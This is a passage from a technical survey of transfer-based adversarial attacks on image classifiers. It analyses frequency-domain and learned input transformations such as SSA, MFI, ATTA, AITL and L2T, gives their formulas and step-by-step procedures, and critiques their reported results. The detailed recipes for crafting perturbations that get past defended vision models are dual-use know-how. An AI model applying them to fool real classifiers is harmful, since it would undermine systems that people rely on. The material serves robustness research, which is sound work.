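One likely reason is that misclassified copies dominate an average of separate gradients, as with SI. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the error signal at the true label's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability that the surrogate assigns to that label. A copy that still clearly shows a dog, with p = 0.95, starts with a signal of 0.05, while a copy so distorted that p is 0.02 starts with 0.98, about twenty times as much. If the surrogate classifies the distorted copy as a jigsaw puzzle, that copy's gradient mostly concerns a picture that the attacker will never submit. The imbalance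 is greatest in the first steps, before the perturbation has lowered p on the intact copies.

The SIA and BSR papers offer a different explanation, that stronger changes make the gradient vary more from copy to copy. Averaging over more copies would solve this if it were the only problem, but it wouldn't help if most copies no longer show the object. An experiment could separate the two explanations by raising the strength and the number of copies together. Both papers vary them separately and find no further gain beyond 20 copies.

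The kind of change matters as well as its strength. Liang and colleagues tuned two other warps in the same ResNet-50 set-up. A thin-plate spline with nine random control points peaked just below 75%, and elastic deformation, which moves every pixel according to a smoothed random pattern, stayed below 70%. Both allow more freedom than moving four corners, which reached 80.7%. They conjecture that bending straight lines damages the object's shape and makes the gradients unreliable. DeCoWA, which also uses a spline but corrects it, averaged 77.2% on these networks, so the correction probably helps, although the two splines may also have differed in other settings.

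Whether a transformation is too strong depends on the surrogate rather than on human viewers. The tests of strength for SIA, BSR and the perspective-invariant attack all used convolutional surrogates, which can rely on local detail. A transformer did poorly in Lin and colleagues' experiment with repeated patches, so transformers may tolerate less shuffling, and the published settings may not be best when one is the surrogate. DeCoWA partly avoids this problem by correcting each warp for the image and surrogate, and later methods fully automate the choice of operations.

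## Changing the image's frequency content

Frequency-based transformations change the strength of an image's coarse and fine patterns without moving any part of the image. A bright sky above a dark field is a coarse pattern, because brightness changes slowly across the image. Fur and grass are fine patterns, which change from one pixel to the next. The attacker separates the patterns, alters their strengths, and turns the result back into pixels for the surrogate to classify.

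### An image as a sum of patterns

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites a grid of pixels as a sum of fixed wave patterns. Each pattern has a coefficient, a number that records how much of it the picture contains. A row of three pixels needs three patterns: (1, 1, 1) for the average brightness, (1, 0, −1) for a slope from left to right, and (1, −2, 1) for the contrast between the middle pixel and its neighbours. For example,

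$$(130, 90, 80) = 100\,(1,1,1) + 25\,(1,0,-1) + 5\,(1,-2,1).$$

The coefficients 100, 25 and 5 contain the same information as the three pixels. A 299 by 299 pixel picture has 89,401 coefficients in each colour channel. In photographs, a few low-frequency coefficients account for most of the total, which is why JPEG compression can discard much of the rest.

For one colour channel x, the transform and its inverse are matrix products:

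$$\mathcal{D}(x) = A x A^{\top}, \qquad \mathcal{D}^{-1}(F) = A^{\top} F A.$$

The rows of A hold the wave patterns, scaled so that A times its transpose is the identity matrix. Both operations are linear and lossless, so an attacker can easily backpropagate through them.

### The spectrum simulation attack

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack*, proposed the spectrum simulation attack (SSA, or SSM in some papers). One step runs as follows:

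1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 16, equal to the budget, to the current image.
2. Apply the DCT to the whole image, one colour channel at a time.
3. Multiply each coefficient by its own random factor between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ, with ρ = 0.5.
4. Apply the inverse transform and compute the loss gradient on the resulting picture.
5. Repeat with new noise and factors until there are N = 20 gradients, and use their average in the I-FGSM or MI-FGSM rule.

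With ξ for the noise, M for the grid of random factors and ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication, each copy is

$$T(x) = \mathcal{D}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{D}(x+\xi) \odot M\big).$$

Suppose that the noise turns the row (130, 90, 80) into (132, 88, 92), whose coefficients are 104, 20 and 8. Random factors of 0.75, 1.4 and 0.5 change these to 78, 28 and 4, and the inverse transform gives

$$78\,(1,1,1) + 28\,(1,0,-1) + 4\,(1,-2,1) = (110, 70, 54).$$

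The row is darker than the original, its slope is slightly steeper and its finest pattern is weaker. If all three factors were the same, only the brightness would change, as in SI. SSA gives every frequency its own factor. The factors average 1 and the noise averages 0, so SSA's copies vary around the original, whereas SI's copies are never brighter than the original.

Long and colleagues observe that the copies differ from the original mainly in colour. This is to be expected if each colour channel has its own factors, because changing a channel's first coefficient strengthens or weakens that colour across the whole picture.

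### Which frequencies a model responds to

The motivation for SSA is a claim about how models differ. Long and colleagues argue that different models look at similar regions of a picture, since the object is in the same place for all of them, but rely on different frequencies. To show this, they define the spectrum saliency map, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image's DCT coefficients:

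$$S = \frac{\partial J\big(f(\mathcal{D}^{-1}(\mathcal{D}(x))),\, y\big)}{\partial \mathcal{D}(x)}.$$

A large entry means that a small change in the strength of that pattern would change the loss a lot. Because of how A is scaled, the map equals the DCT of the ordinary pixel gradient:

$$S = \mathcal{D}\big(\nabla_x J(f(x), y)\big).$$

For a single image, the map therefore contains the same information as the pixel gradient. It becomes more useful when averaged over many images, because each entry always refers to the same pattern, while a given pixel may show a dog in one photo and sky in the next.

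Averaged maps for Inception-v3, Inception-v4, ResNet-152 and a network from ensemble adversarial training look clearly different. Long and colleagues also averaged the maps of SSA's altered copies, and report that this average covers almost all the frequencies the other models respond to. The copies made by SI and Admix cover fewer.

The paper presents the maps as visual evidence but doesn't measure the distance between them. Its claim about regions is an untested intuition and fits poorly with the heat maps that motivated TI and BSR, which differed between some models. Showing that frequency differences are larger than regional ones would require measuring both on the same models.

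In their one comparison, Long and colleagues flipped an image horizontally and found that the pixel gradient changed greatly while the spectrum saliency map changed little. They concluded that analysing pixels is unreliable. But the DCT guarantees much of this result. Flipping the row (130, 90, 80) to (80, 90, 130) changes its coefficients from 100, 25 and 5 to 100, −25 and 5, so only one sign changes. If a network treats mirror images alike, its gradient flips with the image, and the sizes of the map's entries stay the same. The experiment shows that horizontal flips barely affect the map, which doesn't make it more useful for distinguishing models.

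### What the proof establishes

The paper also contains a proof that SSA produces "diverse spectrum saliency maps". It writes the new map as

$$S' = (S + K') \odot M,$$

where K′ is an unspecified matrix that accounts for the change in the gradient. The chain rule gives a more direct version. If g(T(x)) is the pixel gradient at the altered copy, then

$$S' = \mathcal{D}\big(g(T(x))\big) \odot M.$$

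Both formulas show that the transformation can change the map, but not by how much or whether the change brings the map closer to that of any target model. Almost any transformation that alters the gradient, including simple darkening, also changes the map. The randomised surrogate might even respond to frequencies in a way that no trained network does. The evidence that SSA improves transfer therefore comes from experiments.

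### Testing the ingredients

The most informative experiment removed the DCT and its inverse, so that the random factors multiplied individual pixels. The version with the DCT transferred better from all four surrogates, by 15 points when the surrogate was Inception-v3.

Both versions change the image by the same total squared amount on average, because the DCT preserves the sum of squares. The gap therefore can't come from the strength of the change, but it might come from how the change looks. Random factors on pixels produce speckle all over the picture. When the factors are applied to coefficients, they mostly affect brightness, colour and broad shading, because the coefficients for these hold most of a photograph's sum of squares, so the object probably stays easier to recognise. This would explain the gap without any assumption about which frequencies different models use.

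Long and colleagues also varied each setting, using SSA without momentum:

- Noise alone and random factors alone each improved transfer, and using both worked best.
- Success against undefended models rose with the noise level up to 16 and then tended to fall.
- Success rose with ρ up to 0.5 and fell beyond it.
- One copy per step gave the worst transfer. Success rose quickly with more copies at first, and only slowly after 20.
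- Applying the DCT to small blocks, as JPEG does, worked worse than applying it to the whole image. They tried blocks from 8 by 8 pixels up to the full 299 by 299.

The result for blocks makes sense if it matters that the copies stay recognisable. When the image is split into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, each block gets its own random brightness and the picture becomes a patchwork, whereas the brightness changes smoothly when one transform covers the whole image.

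The two transforms add a moderate amount of computing time, taking 0.60 of the 1.89 seconds needed per image on Inception-v3 and 0.58 of the 3.78 seconds on the larger Inception-ResNet-v2.

### Gains over SI and Admix

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16, SSA with momentum succeeded on 88.2% of images against Inception-v4 and 81.0% against ResNet-152. SI with Nesterov momentum succeeded on 76.0% and 67.7%, respectively. SSA computes 20 gradients per step and SI computes five, so part of SSA's lead may come from the extra computation.

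Admix, with 15 gradients per step, is a closer match. Long and colleagues compared it with SSA on nine defences, adding TI and DI to every attack. The average success rates in per cent were:

| Surrogate | SI | Admix | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 47.6 | 66.1 | 74.7 |
| Inception-v4 | 52.1 | 69.4 | 73.8 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 61.3 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 61.6 | 77.7 | 82.2 |

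SSA leads Admix by 4 to 9 points with three surrogates and trails slightly with Inception-ResNet-v2. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via High-Frequency Augmentation and Hierarchical-Gradient Fusion* (Zheng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) later compared the two methods on eight defences, using momentum without TI or DI. SSA led by 1.3 points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and by 8.4 with ResNet-101, trailed by 4.2 with Inception-v4, and was practically level with Inception-ResNet-v2.

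The advantage is more consistent when the surrogate is a ResNet. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which uses ResNet-50, SSA averaged 68.7%, 12.1 percentage points more than Admix.

### Exchanging fine detail between images

The mixed-frequency input method (MFI) takes Admix as its starting point. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples Through Mixed-Frequency Inputs*, split each picture into a low-frequency part and a high-frequency part. Instead of the DCT, they use the closely related Fourier transform, written F below. In these terms, Admix gives the surrogate

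$$F_{low}(x) + F_{high}(x) + \eta F_{low}(x') + \eta F_{high}(x'),$$

where x′ is a picture from another class and η is 0.2. Qian and colleagues object to the second term. Networks trained in the ordinary way rely heavily on fine detail, they argue, so an attack that always sees the original's fine detail will overfit to how the surrogate uses it.

The hard version of MFI replaces this detail completely with detail from the other picture and adds Gaussian noise:

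$$\tilde x = F^{-1}\big(F_{low}(x) + F_{high}(x')\big) + \xi.$$

The soft version blends the two high-frequency parts in a random proportion:

$$\tilde x = F^{-1}\big(F_{low}(x) + (1-\lambda)F_{high}(x) + \lambda F_{high}(x')\big) + \xi,$$

with λ between 0 and 1. The rest of each step, including its 15 gradients, is the same as in Admix.

The exchange replaces only the components outside a circle of radius 100 in the spectrum. In an image 299 pixels wide, these components have periods shorter than about three pixels. They make up 65% of all components but carry only the finest texture, so a dog, for example, keeps its shape, colours and markings.

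With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the hard version succeeded on 80.7% of images against ResNet-50 and the soft version on 82.4%, compared with 40.3% for MI-FGSM. In an ablation test, the other image's fine detail helped most against undefended models, while noise helped most against adversarially trained ones.

Qian and colleagues justify the noise as a simple substitute for the other picture's low-frequency part. They say Gaussian noise concentrates its energy at low frequencies, but noise drawn independently for each pixel spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies. It may still help by adding variety and disturbing fine detail.

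Results from the soft version also count against their explanation. If removing the original's fine detail were essential, success should rise with the share exchanged, but changing the maximum of λ made little difference. The noise may hide the effect, since its standard deviation of 32 is large enough to obscure much of the finest texture in both pictures.

In the benchmark, MFI averaged 67.8%, just below SSA. MFI led by 8.2 points against randomized smoothing and 11.5 against diffusion purification, while SSA led on seven of the eight undefended models. One possible reason is that MFI uses noise twice as strong as SSA's, an explanation consistent with Qian and colleagues' test of the ingredients.

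### Randomising, blurring and restricting

Several kinds of attack work with frequencies, and they differ in what they change:

| Operation | What it changes | Effect on the final perturbation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomising the image's frequencies | The copy that the surrogate classifies | All frequencies remain available | SSA, MFI |
| Blurring the gradient | The gradient before the sign step | Fine patterns become weaker | TI |
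| Restricting the perturbation | The perturbation itself | Only chosen frequencies remain | Low-frequency attacks by Sharma and colleagues |

A gradient of (4, −5, 1) over three pixels shows the difference. The plain sign step moves the pixels up, down and up. Blurring the gradient with the kernel (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), with the end pixels repeated at the edges, gives (1.75, −1.25, −0.5), so the third pixel moves down instead. If the perturbation is restricted to an average and a slope, it cannot move the pixels up, down and up, whatever the gradient. Randomising the image's frequencies before computing the gradient produces a different gradient, but any combination of signs remains possible.

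SSA also affects the gradient, because backpropagation through the transformation multiplies the gradient's coefficients by the same random factors M. But these factors average 1 at every frequency, whereas a blur weakens fine patterns at every step.

The way an attacker builds a perturbation can also concentrate it in low frequencies. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes an attack that changes an image's compressed representation and then decodes it into pixels. Its perturbations contained more low-frequency energy than those of attacks that change pixels directly, a difference the paper attributes to the decoder.

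### High or low frequencies

The Frequency-Space Attack of Zheng and colleagues randomises the image's frequency content and blurs the gradient. At each step, it makes 20 copies of the image with random changes to their Fourier spectrum, meant to be strongest at high frequencies. It then repeatedly blurs and shrinks the gradient, enlarges the resulting versions to full size, and takes their weighted sum. The coarsest of the five versions has about 2.4 times the weight of the unblurred one.

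Each half of the Frequency-Space Attack improved on MI-FGSM by itself, and the combination did best. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the full attack averaged 68.1% over eight defences, compared with 34.1% for SSA. Much of this 34-point lead probably comes from gradient blur, which SSA lacked in this comparison. With TI and DI added, SSA scored higher in Long and colleagues' tests than the Frequency-Space Attack did here on six of the seven defences that both papers used, though the set-ups may differ in other ways.

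The emphasis on high frequencies is also uncertain. The printed formula weights the noise by pixel position before the Fourier transform. This makes the noise strongest in the bottom right corner of the image and doesn't emphasise high frequencies. The experiments may have used a different formula, but the paper doesn't compare weighted and unweighted noise.

Other methods favour the opposite end of the spectrum. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025) multiplies each DCT coefficient by

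$$1 + \gamma E,$$

where E is the coefficient's normalised size and γ sets the strength. Large coefficients grow the most, and in photographs these are mostly at low frequencies. *Exploring Frequencies via Feature Mixing and Meta-Learning for Improving Adversarial Transferability* (2024) likewise argues for attacking an image's low-frequency part when the target is a defended model.

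## Learned and searched transformations

Researchers chose each transformation described so far by hand, tried several strengths and kept the one that transferred best. The methods below automate part of that choice. Some train a network to alter the image, some predict which standard operations suit it, and one changes how it selects operations during the attack. Applying varied transformations at random already improves transfer, so the important comparison for each method is with random draws from the same operations.

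### Looking for the transformation that undoes the attack

DeCoWA adjusts each warp so that the surrogate recognises the object more easily, then attacks the warped copy. Two earlier methods applied the same idea to other transformations, finding the change that best counteracts the perturbation and then making the perturbation withstand it.

In *Defense-guided Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2020) propose an attack that searches at each step for the rotation, scaling and shift that give the surrogate the lowest loss, and computes the gradient with those changes applied. It rotates the image by up to 18 degrees, scales it by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1, and shifts it by up to 15 pixels. They first checked that such changes act as a defence, and found that the surrogate's average loss on 1,000 adversarial images was highest with no change and fell when they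 rotated, scaled or shifted the images. The attack needs no training data, but the paper doesn't explain how it searches for the minimum or how many extra evaluations this takes.

The paper compares this choice with random values for the same three operations. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, random values succeeded on 86.1% of images against Inception-v4, chosen values on 88.0%, and DI on 74.5%. Across all 15 pairings of a surrogate with another model, choosing the values added 2.3 percentage points on average and at most 4.1. Most of the improvement over DI therefore came from using the three operations, even with random values.

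The printed algorithm also mistakenly adds each step's perturbation to the transformed image instead of the original, so the image would rotate and shift a little more at every step. The experiments presumably used different code.

ATTA, the adversarial transformation-enhanced transfer attack, replaces the three operations with a small neural network. Wu, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Adversarial Transformations*, argue that an attacker can't list every relevant distortion and tune it for each image, but can train a network to find harmful ones. With θ for the weights of the network T, the aim is

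$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; J\big(f(T_\theta(x^{adv})),\, y\big),$$

on the condition that the surrogate still classifies the altered clean image correctly. In practice, the network learns by minimising

$$J\big(f(T_\theta(x^{adv})), y\big) + J\big(f(T_\theta(x)), y\big) + 10\,\|x^{adv}-T_\theta(x^{adv})\|_2.$$

The first term rewards the network for restoring the correct label of the adversarial image. The second keeps it from spoiling the clean image, and the third penalises large changes. Training alternates ten updates of the adversarial image with one update of the network, for ten rounds. The images come from ImageNet's training set, but the paper doesn't report how many were used.

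The attacker then freezes the network and runs I-FGSM on the sum of two losses, one for the current image and one for the same image after it passes through T. This takes two gradients per step. The trained networks blurred images, sharpened them or changed their colours.

T has only two layers, with about 2,400 weights. Larger versions did worse, as these success rates in per cent show, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate:

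| Transformation network | Inception-v4 | Inception-v3, ensemble adversarial training, first version |
|---|---|---|
| None (I-FGSM) | 32.3 | 11.8 |
| First layer with 4 by 4 kernels | 42.8 | 19.3 |
| First layer with 16 by 16 kernels (ATTA) | 52.9 | 25.1 |
| First layer with 32 by 32 kernels | 31.6 | 15.9 |
| Two layers with 32 by 32 kernels, then the final layer | 34.1 | 12.3 |

Wu and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, since a larger network can adapt too closely to the attack it trains against. Larger networks may also have needed more training. The attack could also adapt to the frozen network, because ATTA's perturbation only has to remain adversarial after one fixed function, whereas the defence-guided attack searches for a new weak point at every step.

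Comparing ATTA with I-FGSM can't show whether training the network matters, because a random blur might also help. An untrained network of the same size, or random blurring and sharpening, would have been a better comparison. When Wu and colleagues added ATTA to a combination of SI, Nesterov momentum, TI and DI, success on Inception-v4 rose by only 1.6 points.

In *Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack*, Yuan, Zhang and Shan (2021) find it counterintuitive that ATTA scored 85.9% against the denoiser trained on classifier outputs but only 52.9% against undefended Inception-v4. They couldn't reproduce the attack from the ATTA paper and got no reply from its authors.

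*Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of ATTA. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, its success rate averaged 23.1% over ten models, compared with 40.5% for MI-FGSM. But this version fooled the surrogate on only 50.9% of images, whereas Wu and colleagues had reported 100%, so it probably differed from the original in some important way.

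### Predicting which operations will transfer

ATTA learns its transformations from the surrogate model alone. AutoMA and the Adaptive Image Transformation Learner (AITL) choose from a list of standard operations, and both are trained before the attack begins.

AutoMA (automatic model augmentation), a 2021 method, searches for a good augmentation policy, a rule for choosing operations and their strengths, from ten types of operation. The search uses proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that tries out choices and makes those with higher rewards more likely, so the reward does not need a usable gradient. When Zhu and colleagues reran AutoMA, they trained the policy on 1,000 ImageNet images kept separate from the test images. The attack then averages gradients over five transformed copies per step, each altered by a single operation.

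The ranking of colour paths in PAM (Zhang, Huang and colleagues) is a much smaller search of this kind. *AutoAugment Input Transformation for Highly Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) makes the search differentiable, so backpropagation can update the policy.

AITL chooses a sequence of four operations for each image from a list of 20. The list includes shifts, rotations, shears, crops, SI's darkening and Admix, along with changes of colour and contrast. Yuan and colleagues train it as follows:

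1. Take an image, draw four operations at random, and run MI-FGSM through them on a small classifier, MobileNet-v2.
2. Test the adversarial image on ten other classifiers and record the share it fools.
3. Train a network to predict this share from the image and the four operations.
4. Train an encoder to turn the operations into a list of continuous numbers, and a decoder to turn the numbers back into operations.

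AITL encodes operations as numbers because an attacker can't compute a gradient over a choice such as "rotate or crop". To attack a new image, it encodes four random operations, takes one gradient step to raise the predicted success, and decodes the result into four new operations. It does this from five random starting points and uses all five resulting sequences at every step of the attack, so each step requires five gradients.

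The prediction networks are small, so most of the computation goes into producing the training examples. Ten passes over 1,000 images, with a new draw of operations each time, require 10,000 complete attacks and 100,000 tests on other classifiers. Even so, training covers only ten of the 160,000 possible sequences for each image.

The random baseline also uses four operations and five copies. It draws from only 12 of the 20 operations, because Yuan and colleagues had noticed that the trained AITL rarely chose most of the colour changes and left these out. Random choice therefore already benefits from something AITL had learned. The table averages their success rates, in per cent, over six undefended models and eleven defences, with a budget of 16:

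| Surrogate | Undefended, random | Undefended, AITL | Defended, random | Defended, AITL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 86.0 | 92.8 | 44.8 | 61.0 |
| Inception-v4 | 85.6 | 92.5 | 50.2 | 68.8 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 88.3 | 92.3 | 59.9 | 72.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 84.2 | 86.3 | 60.1 | 64.7 |

The AITL results are the best evidence that learned transformations can improve on random ones. The gain against defended models is large for three of the surrogates, and it isn't due to longer sequences of operations. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, AITL with only two operations succeeded on 64.6% of images against the first of the networks from ensemble adversarial training, compared with 49.8% for four random operations.

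Yuan and colleagues' experiments with AITL don't show that different images need different operations. AITL chose SI's darkening more often than any other operation, and chose geometric changes more often than colour changes. An attacker could use these same frequencies for every image. If that worked as well as AITL, learning would help only by identifying which operations are generally good, and predicting operations for each image would be unnecessary. Yuan and colleagues tested uniform random choice and one fixed combination, but not this alternative.

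AutoMA compares less well with random choice. Its paper reports that examples crafted on Inception-v3 reached 91.2% on Inception-v4 and 49.2% on the same adversarially trained network. Yuan and colleagues' random baseline reached 94.0% and 49.8% with the same number of copies. The baseline applied four operations to each copy, while AutoMA applied one, so longer random sequences seem to make up for the lack of a search. The figures come from two papers, so small differences between them mean little.

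### Changing the probabilities during the attack

Learning to Transform (L2T) needs no training beforehand. It draws from a pool of 100 operations (ten types at ten strengths each) and adjusts how often it draws each one as the attack proceeds.

Zhu and colleagues motivate this with a small experiment on five images, in which the operation that fooled the most models differed between images and between steps. An attacker can't try every sequence, because five operations over ten steps already allow 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million.

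Write p_o for the probability of drawing operation o, and φ for a transformation made of K operations in a row. The probability of drawing φ is the product of its operations' probabilities:

$$P(\varphi) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_{o_k}.$$

One step of L2T runs as follows:

1. Draw L = 10 transformations, each consisting of K = 2 operations.
2. Average the gradients of the ten transformed copies and take an MI-FGSM step.
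3. Apply the same ten transformations to the updated image and record the surrogate's loss on each copy.
4. Change the probabilities by

$$p \leftarrow p + \rho\, g_p, \qquad g_o = \sum_{l=1}^{L} J\big(f(\varphi_l(x_{t+1})),\, y\big)\, \frac{\partial P(\varphi_l)}{\partial p_o}, \qquad \rho = 0.01.$$

Here g_p is the list of the values g_o for all operations. Suppose that every operation starts with a probability of 0.01, L2T draws rotation followed by darkening, and the resulting loss is 5. The derivative of the product with respect to rotation's probability is darkening's probability, so rotation's probability increases by 0.01 × 5 × 0.01 = 0.0005, from 1% to 1.05%, before any rescaling to make the probabilities add up to 1.

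The rule favours operations that leave the surrogate's loss high, whereas the defence-guided attack looks for the lowest loss. A high loss may mean that the perturbation survives the operation, but it may also mean that the operation has ruined the image. For example, one operation in L2T's pool divides all pixel values by 1,024, which would produce a high loss on almost any image, attacked or not.

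A ten-step L2T attack computes 100 gradients, about half as many as SIA and BSR need, and evaluates the loss another 100 times. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16, L2T's attack success rate averaged 90.0% over ten undefended models, including the surrogate, compared with 83.0% for BSR, 80.7% for AITL and 78.6% for AutoMA. L2T also had the highest average with each of the nine other surrogates.

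Zhu and colleagues report that random choice averaged 52.4% in the same set-up, almost 38 points below learned choice. That gap may overstate the benefit of learning, because random operations did slightly worse than MI-FGSM with no transformation, which averaged 54.3%. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, random operations raised MI-FGSM's success on Inception-v4 from 52.2% to 94.0%.

Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues makes it unlikely that learning explains the gap. L2T still averaged 75.7% when they ran it with a single transformation per step. That attack draws only 20 operations in total from the pool of 100, so most operations never come up and the update rule has almost nothing to learn from. It should perform much like random choice, but it scored 23 points higher than the random baseline. The baseline must have differed in some other way, but Zhu and colleagues say only that it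 chooses a transformation at random in each step.

The size of the updates supports the same conclusion. A full attack makes 200 draws, an average of two for each operation. In the example above, two draws raise a probability from 1% to 1.1%, or to only 1.4% with a loss of 20. The actual updates may be larger or smaller, because the paper samples the starting values from a normal distribution, which also produces negative numbers, and doesn't explain how these values become probabilities.

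L2T's lead over hand-designed attacks may come from applying two operations in a row. With one operation per transformation it averaged 82.6%, about the same as BSR and SIA, and with two it averaged 90.0%. Going from two operations to five added only another 2 points. Testing L2T with frozen probabilities but the same pool, number of copies and number of operations would show how much the learning contributes.

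### Does a learned policy overfit?

A learned policy can overfit to the models used to train it, just as a perturbation can overfit to its surrogate. Yuan and colleagues checked for this by testing AITL on images and models not used in its training. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, AITL beat random choice on all 17 other models, so what it learned carried over to new networks.

Two of the defended models used to test AITL resembled one of its eleven training models. The training model was an adversarially trained Inception-v3, and the two test models were Inception-v3 networks from ensemble adversarial training. This resemblance may partly explain AITL's large gain on those two, but AITL also gained 21 points against the denoiser, which no training model resembled as closely.

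All eleven training models were convolutional, which raises the question of whether AITL suits transformers. Zhu and colleagues ran it with its original weights, and its results with ResNet-18 as the surrogate were uneven (success rates in per cent):

| Attack | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AITL | 91.8 | 91.2 | 47.5 | 51.8 | 68.9 | 71.2 |
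| BSR | 88.9 | 90.2 | 46.1 | 58.7 | 77.7 | 77.6 |
| DEM | 92.2 | 90.4 | 46.9 | 45.0 | 67.7 | 64.3 |

AITL does better than BSR on the two convolutional networks and worse on three of the four networks with transformer layers. One would expect this of a policy tuned on convolutional networks, but DEM, which has no learned policy, shows the same pattern. Resizing and similar operations may suit convolutional targets better than shuffled blocks do, in which case AITL's weakness would come from its list of operations.

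Access to eleven models is a considerable advantage because an attacker could compute gradients on all of them. Dong and colleagues doubled I-FGSM's success on Inception-v3 by using three surrogates instead of one. Yuan and colleagues compare AITL with attacks on several surrogates, but in that comparison AITL computes gradients on four surrogates and also uses the policy trained with eleven other models. They don't compare it with an attack that uses those eleven models directly. However, an attacker can download and reuse a trained policy without having the models used to train it.

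L2T avoids this problem because it uses only the surrogate's loss. However, Zhu and colleagues studied the number of operations and copies by attacking ResNet-18 and testing on the same nine networks used in the main results, so the test models may have influenced these settings. L2T's lead with the other nine surrogates suggests that this didn't matter much.

### Many random operators and perturbations

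Operator-perturbation-based stochastic optimisation (OPS) returns to random choice and draws many more copies. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, Guo (2025) argues that the target model lies in a neighbourhood of the surrogate in the hypothesis space, the set of all functions that a classifier could compute, so an attacker should sample other functions from that neighbourhood. Sampling functions directly is difficult, so OPS instead puts an input transformation, which the paper calls an operator, in front of the surrogate, or adds a fixed perturbation to the surrogate's input.

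This extends model augmentation from transformations to added perturbations. The neighbourhood argument explains why the resulting models might help, but it doesn't show that they resemble the target, since such a model and the target can both be close to the surrogate and differ from it in opposite directions.

With T for a random operator and ξ for a random perturbation that the attacker adds only while computing gradients, the objective is

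$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{T,\,\xi}\; J\big(f(T(x+\delta+\xi)),\, y\big).$$

*The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026), which combines OPS with a new update rule, spells out the gradient estimate. Each step draws N_e perturbations and, for each of them, N_p operators. It also includes the gradient of the unaltered image:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{N_e N_p + 1}\Big(\nabla_{x_t} J(f(x_t), y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N_e}\sum_{j=1}^{N_p} \nabla_{x_t} J\big(f(T_{ij}(x_t+\xi_i)),\, y\big)\Big).$$

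The number of gradients per step grows with the product of the number of perturbations and the number of operators applied to each. Ten perturbations with ten operators each would require 101 gradients per step, or 1,010 for a ten-step attack, about ten times as many as L2T. Guo reports that OPS succeeds more often than earlier methods and uses less computation, on both images and 3D point clouds.

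OPS already samples at random, so it has no policy to compare with random choice. It would make a demanding baseline for learned methods if both used the same operators and the same number of gradients. AITL also benefits from extra copies, even though its policy is learned. Increasing the number of copies from five to 15 raises its success rate from 95.8% to 98.5% when transferring from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, and from 69.9% to 80.4% against the first of the ensemble-trained networks.

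A newer method adapts how strongly it changes the input instead of which operation it applies. Mi (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Local Perturbation Augmentation*, argues that attacks which optimise one perturbation for the whole image tend to follow a single gradient path into a local optimum. Mi's attack uses local perturbations to create several smaller search spaces, and varies a coefficient as it runs to help explore them.

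## Combining transformations with each other and with other techniques

Admix changes the image before the surrogate classifies it, TI changes the gradient afterwards, and momentum changes how the gradients of successive steps add up. An attacker can therefore use all three in the same step. Many of the highest success rates come from such combinations, usually computed on several surrogates, so it is hard to tell how much each part contributes.

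### One step of a combined attack

Lin and colleagues printed the full order of operations for SI, DI, TI and Nesterov momentum. With Admix's mixtures in place of SI's copies, one step runs as follows:

1. Choose the point at which to compute gradients. Ordinary momentum uses the current image, and Nesterov momentum uses a point slightly ahead of it.
2. Make Admix's 15 copies, which are three mixtures at five intensities each.
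3. Resize and pad each copy with probability p, using a new random draw each time.
4. Compute the surrogate's loss on each copy for the original label, and carry each gradient back to the original pixels.
5. Average the 15 gradients.
6. Blur the average with the TI kernel.
7. Normalise the result and add it to the accumulated gradient.
8. Take the sign step and clip.

With D for random resizing and padding, W for the TI kernel and ordinary momentum, the step is

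$$\bar g = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{x'}\sum_{i=0}^{4}\nabla_{x_t} J\Big(f\big(D\big(\tfrac{1}{2^i}(x_t+0.2\,x')\big)\big),\,y\Big),$$

$$g_{t+1}=\mu g_t+\frac{W*\bar g}{\|W*\bar g\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\}.$$

Momentum carries over gradients from earlier steps, which steadies the direction of the attack. Nesterov's look-ahead computes the gradient near the point where momentum is taking the image, so the attack can correct its direction sooner. Additional surrogates contribute different trained weights, which changing the input cannot do. All three can be combined with any input transformation.

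The third item also increases the number of random DI draws per step, from one with DI alone to five with SI and 15 with Admix. When SI improves an attack that already includes DI, some of the gain may come from the extra draws.

### Where the order matters

Some operations can be applied in either order. Darkening a copy and then padding it with zeros gives the same image as padding it first. Averaging and blurring are both linear, so blurring the average of 15 gradients gives the same result as blurring each gradient and then averaging.

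Mixing has to come before darkening. If the original pixel is 100 and the added picture's pixel is 200, mixing at a strength of 0.2 adds 40. In the darkest copy, mixing first gives (100 + 40)/16 = 8.75, most of it from the original. Darkening first gives 100/16 + 40 = 46.25, nearly all of it from the added picture.

Normalisation has to follow averaging. Normalising each gradient separately would give a nearly black copy as much influence as the full-intensity one.

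The attacker should blur the gradient before taking its sign. Blurring the signs instead would partly cancel opposite signs at neighbouring pixels, so many pixels would move by less than the full step.

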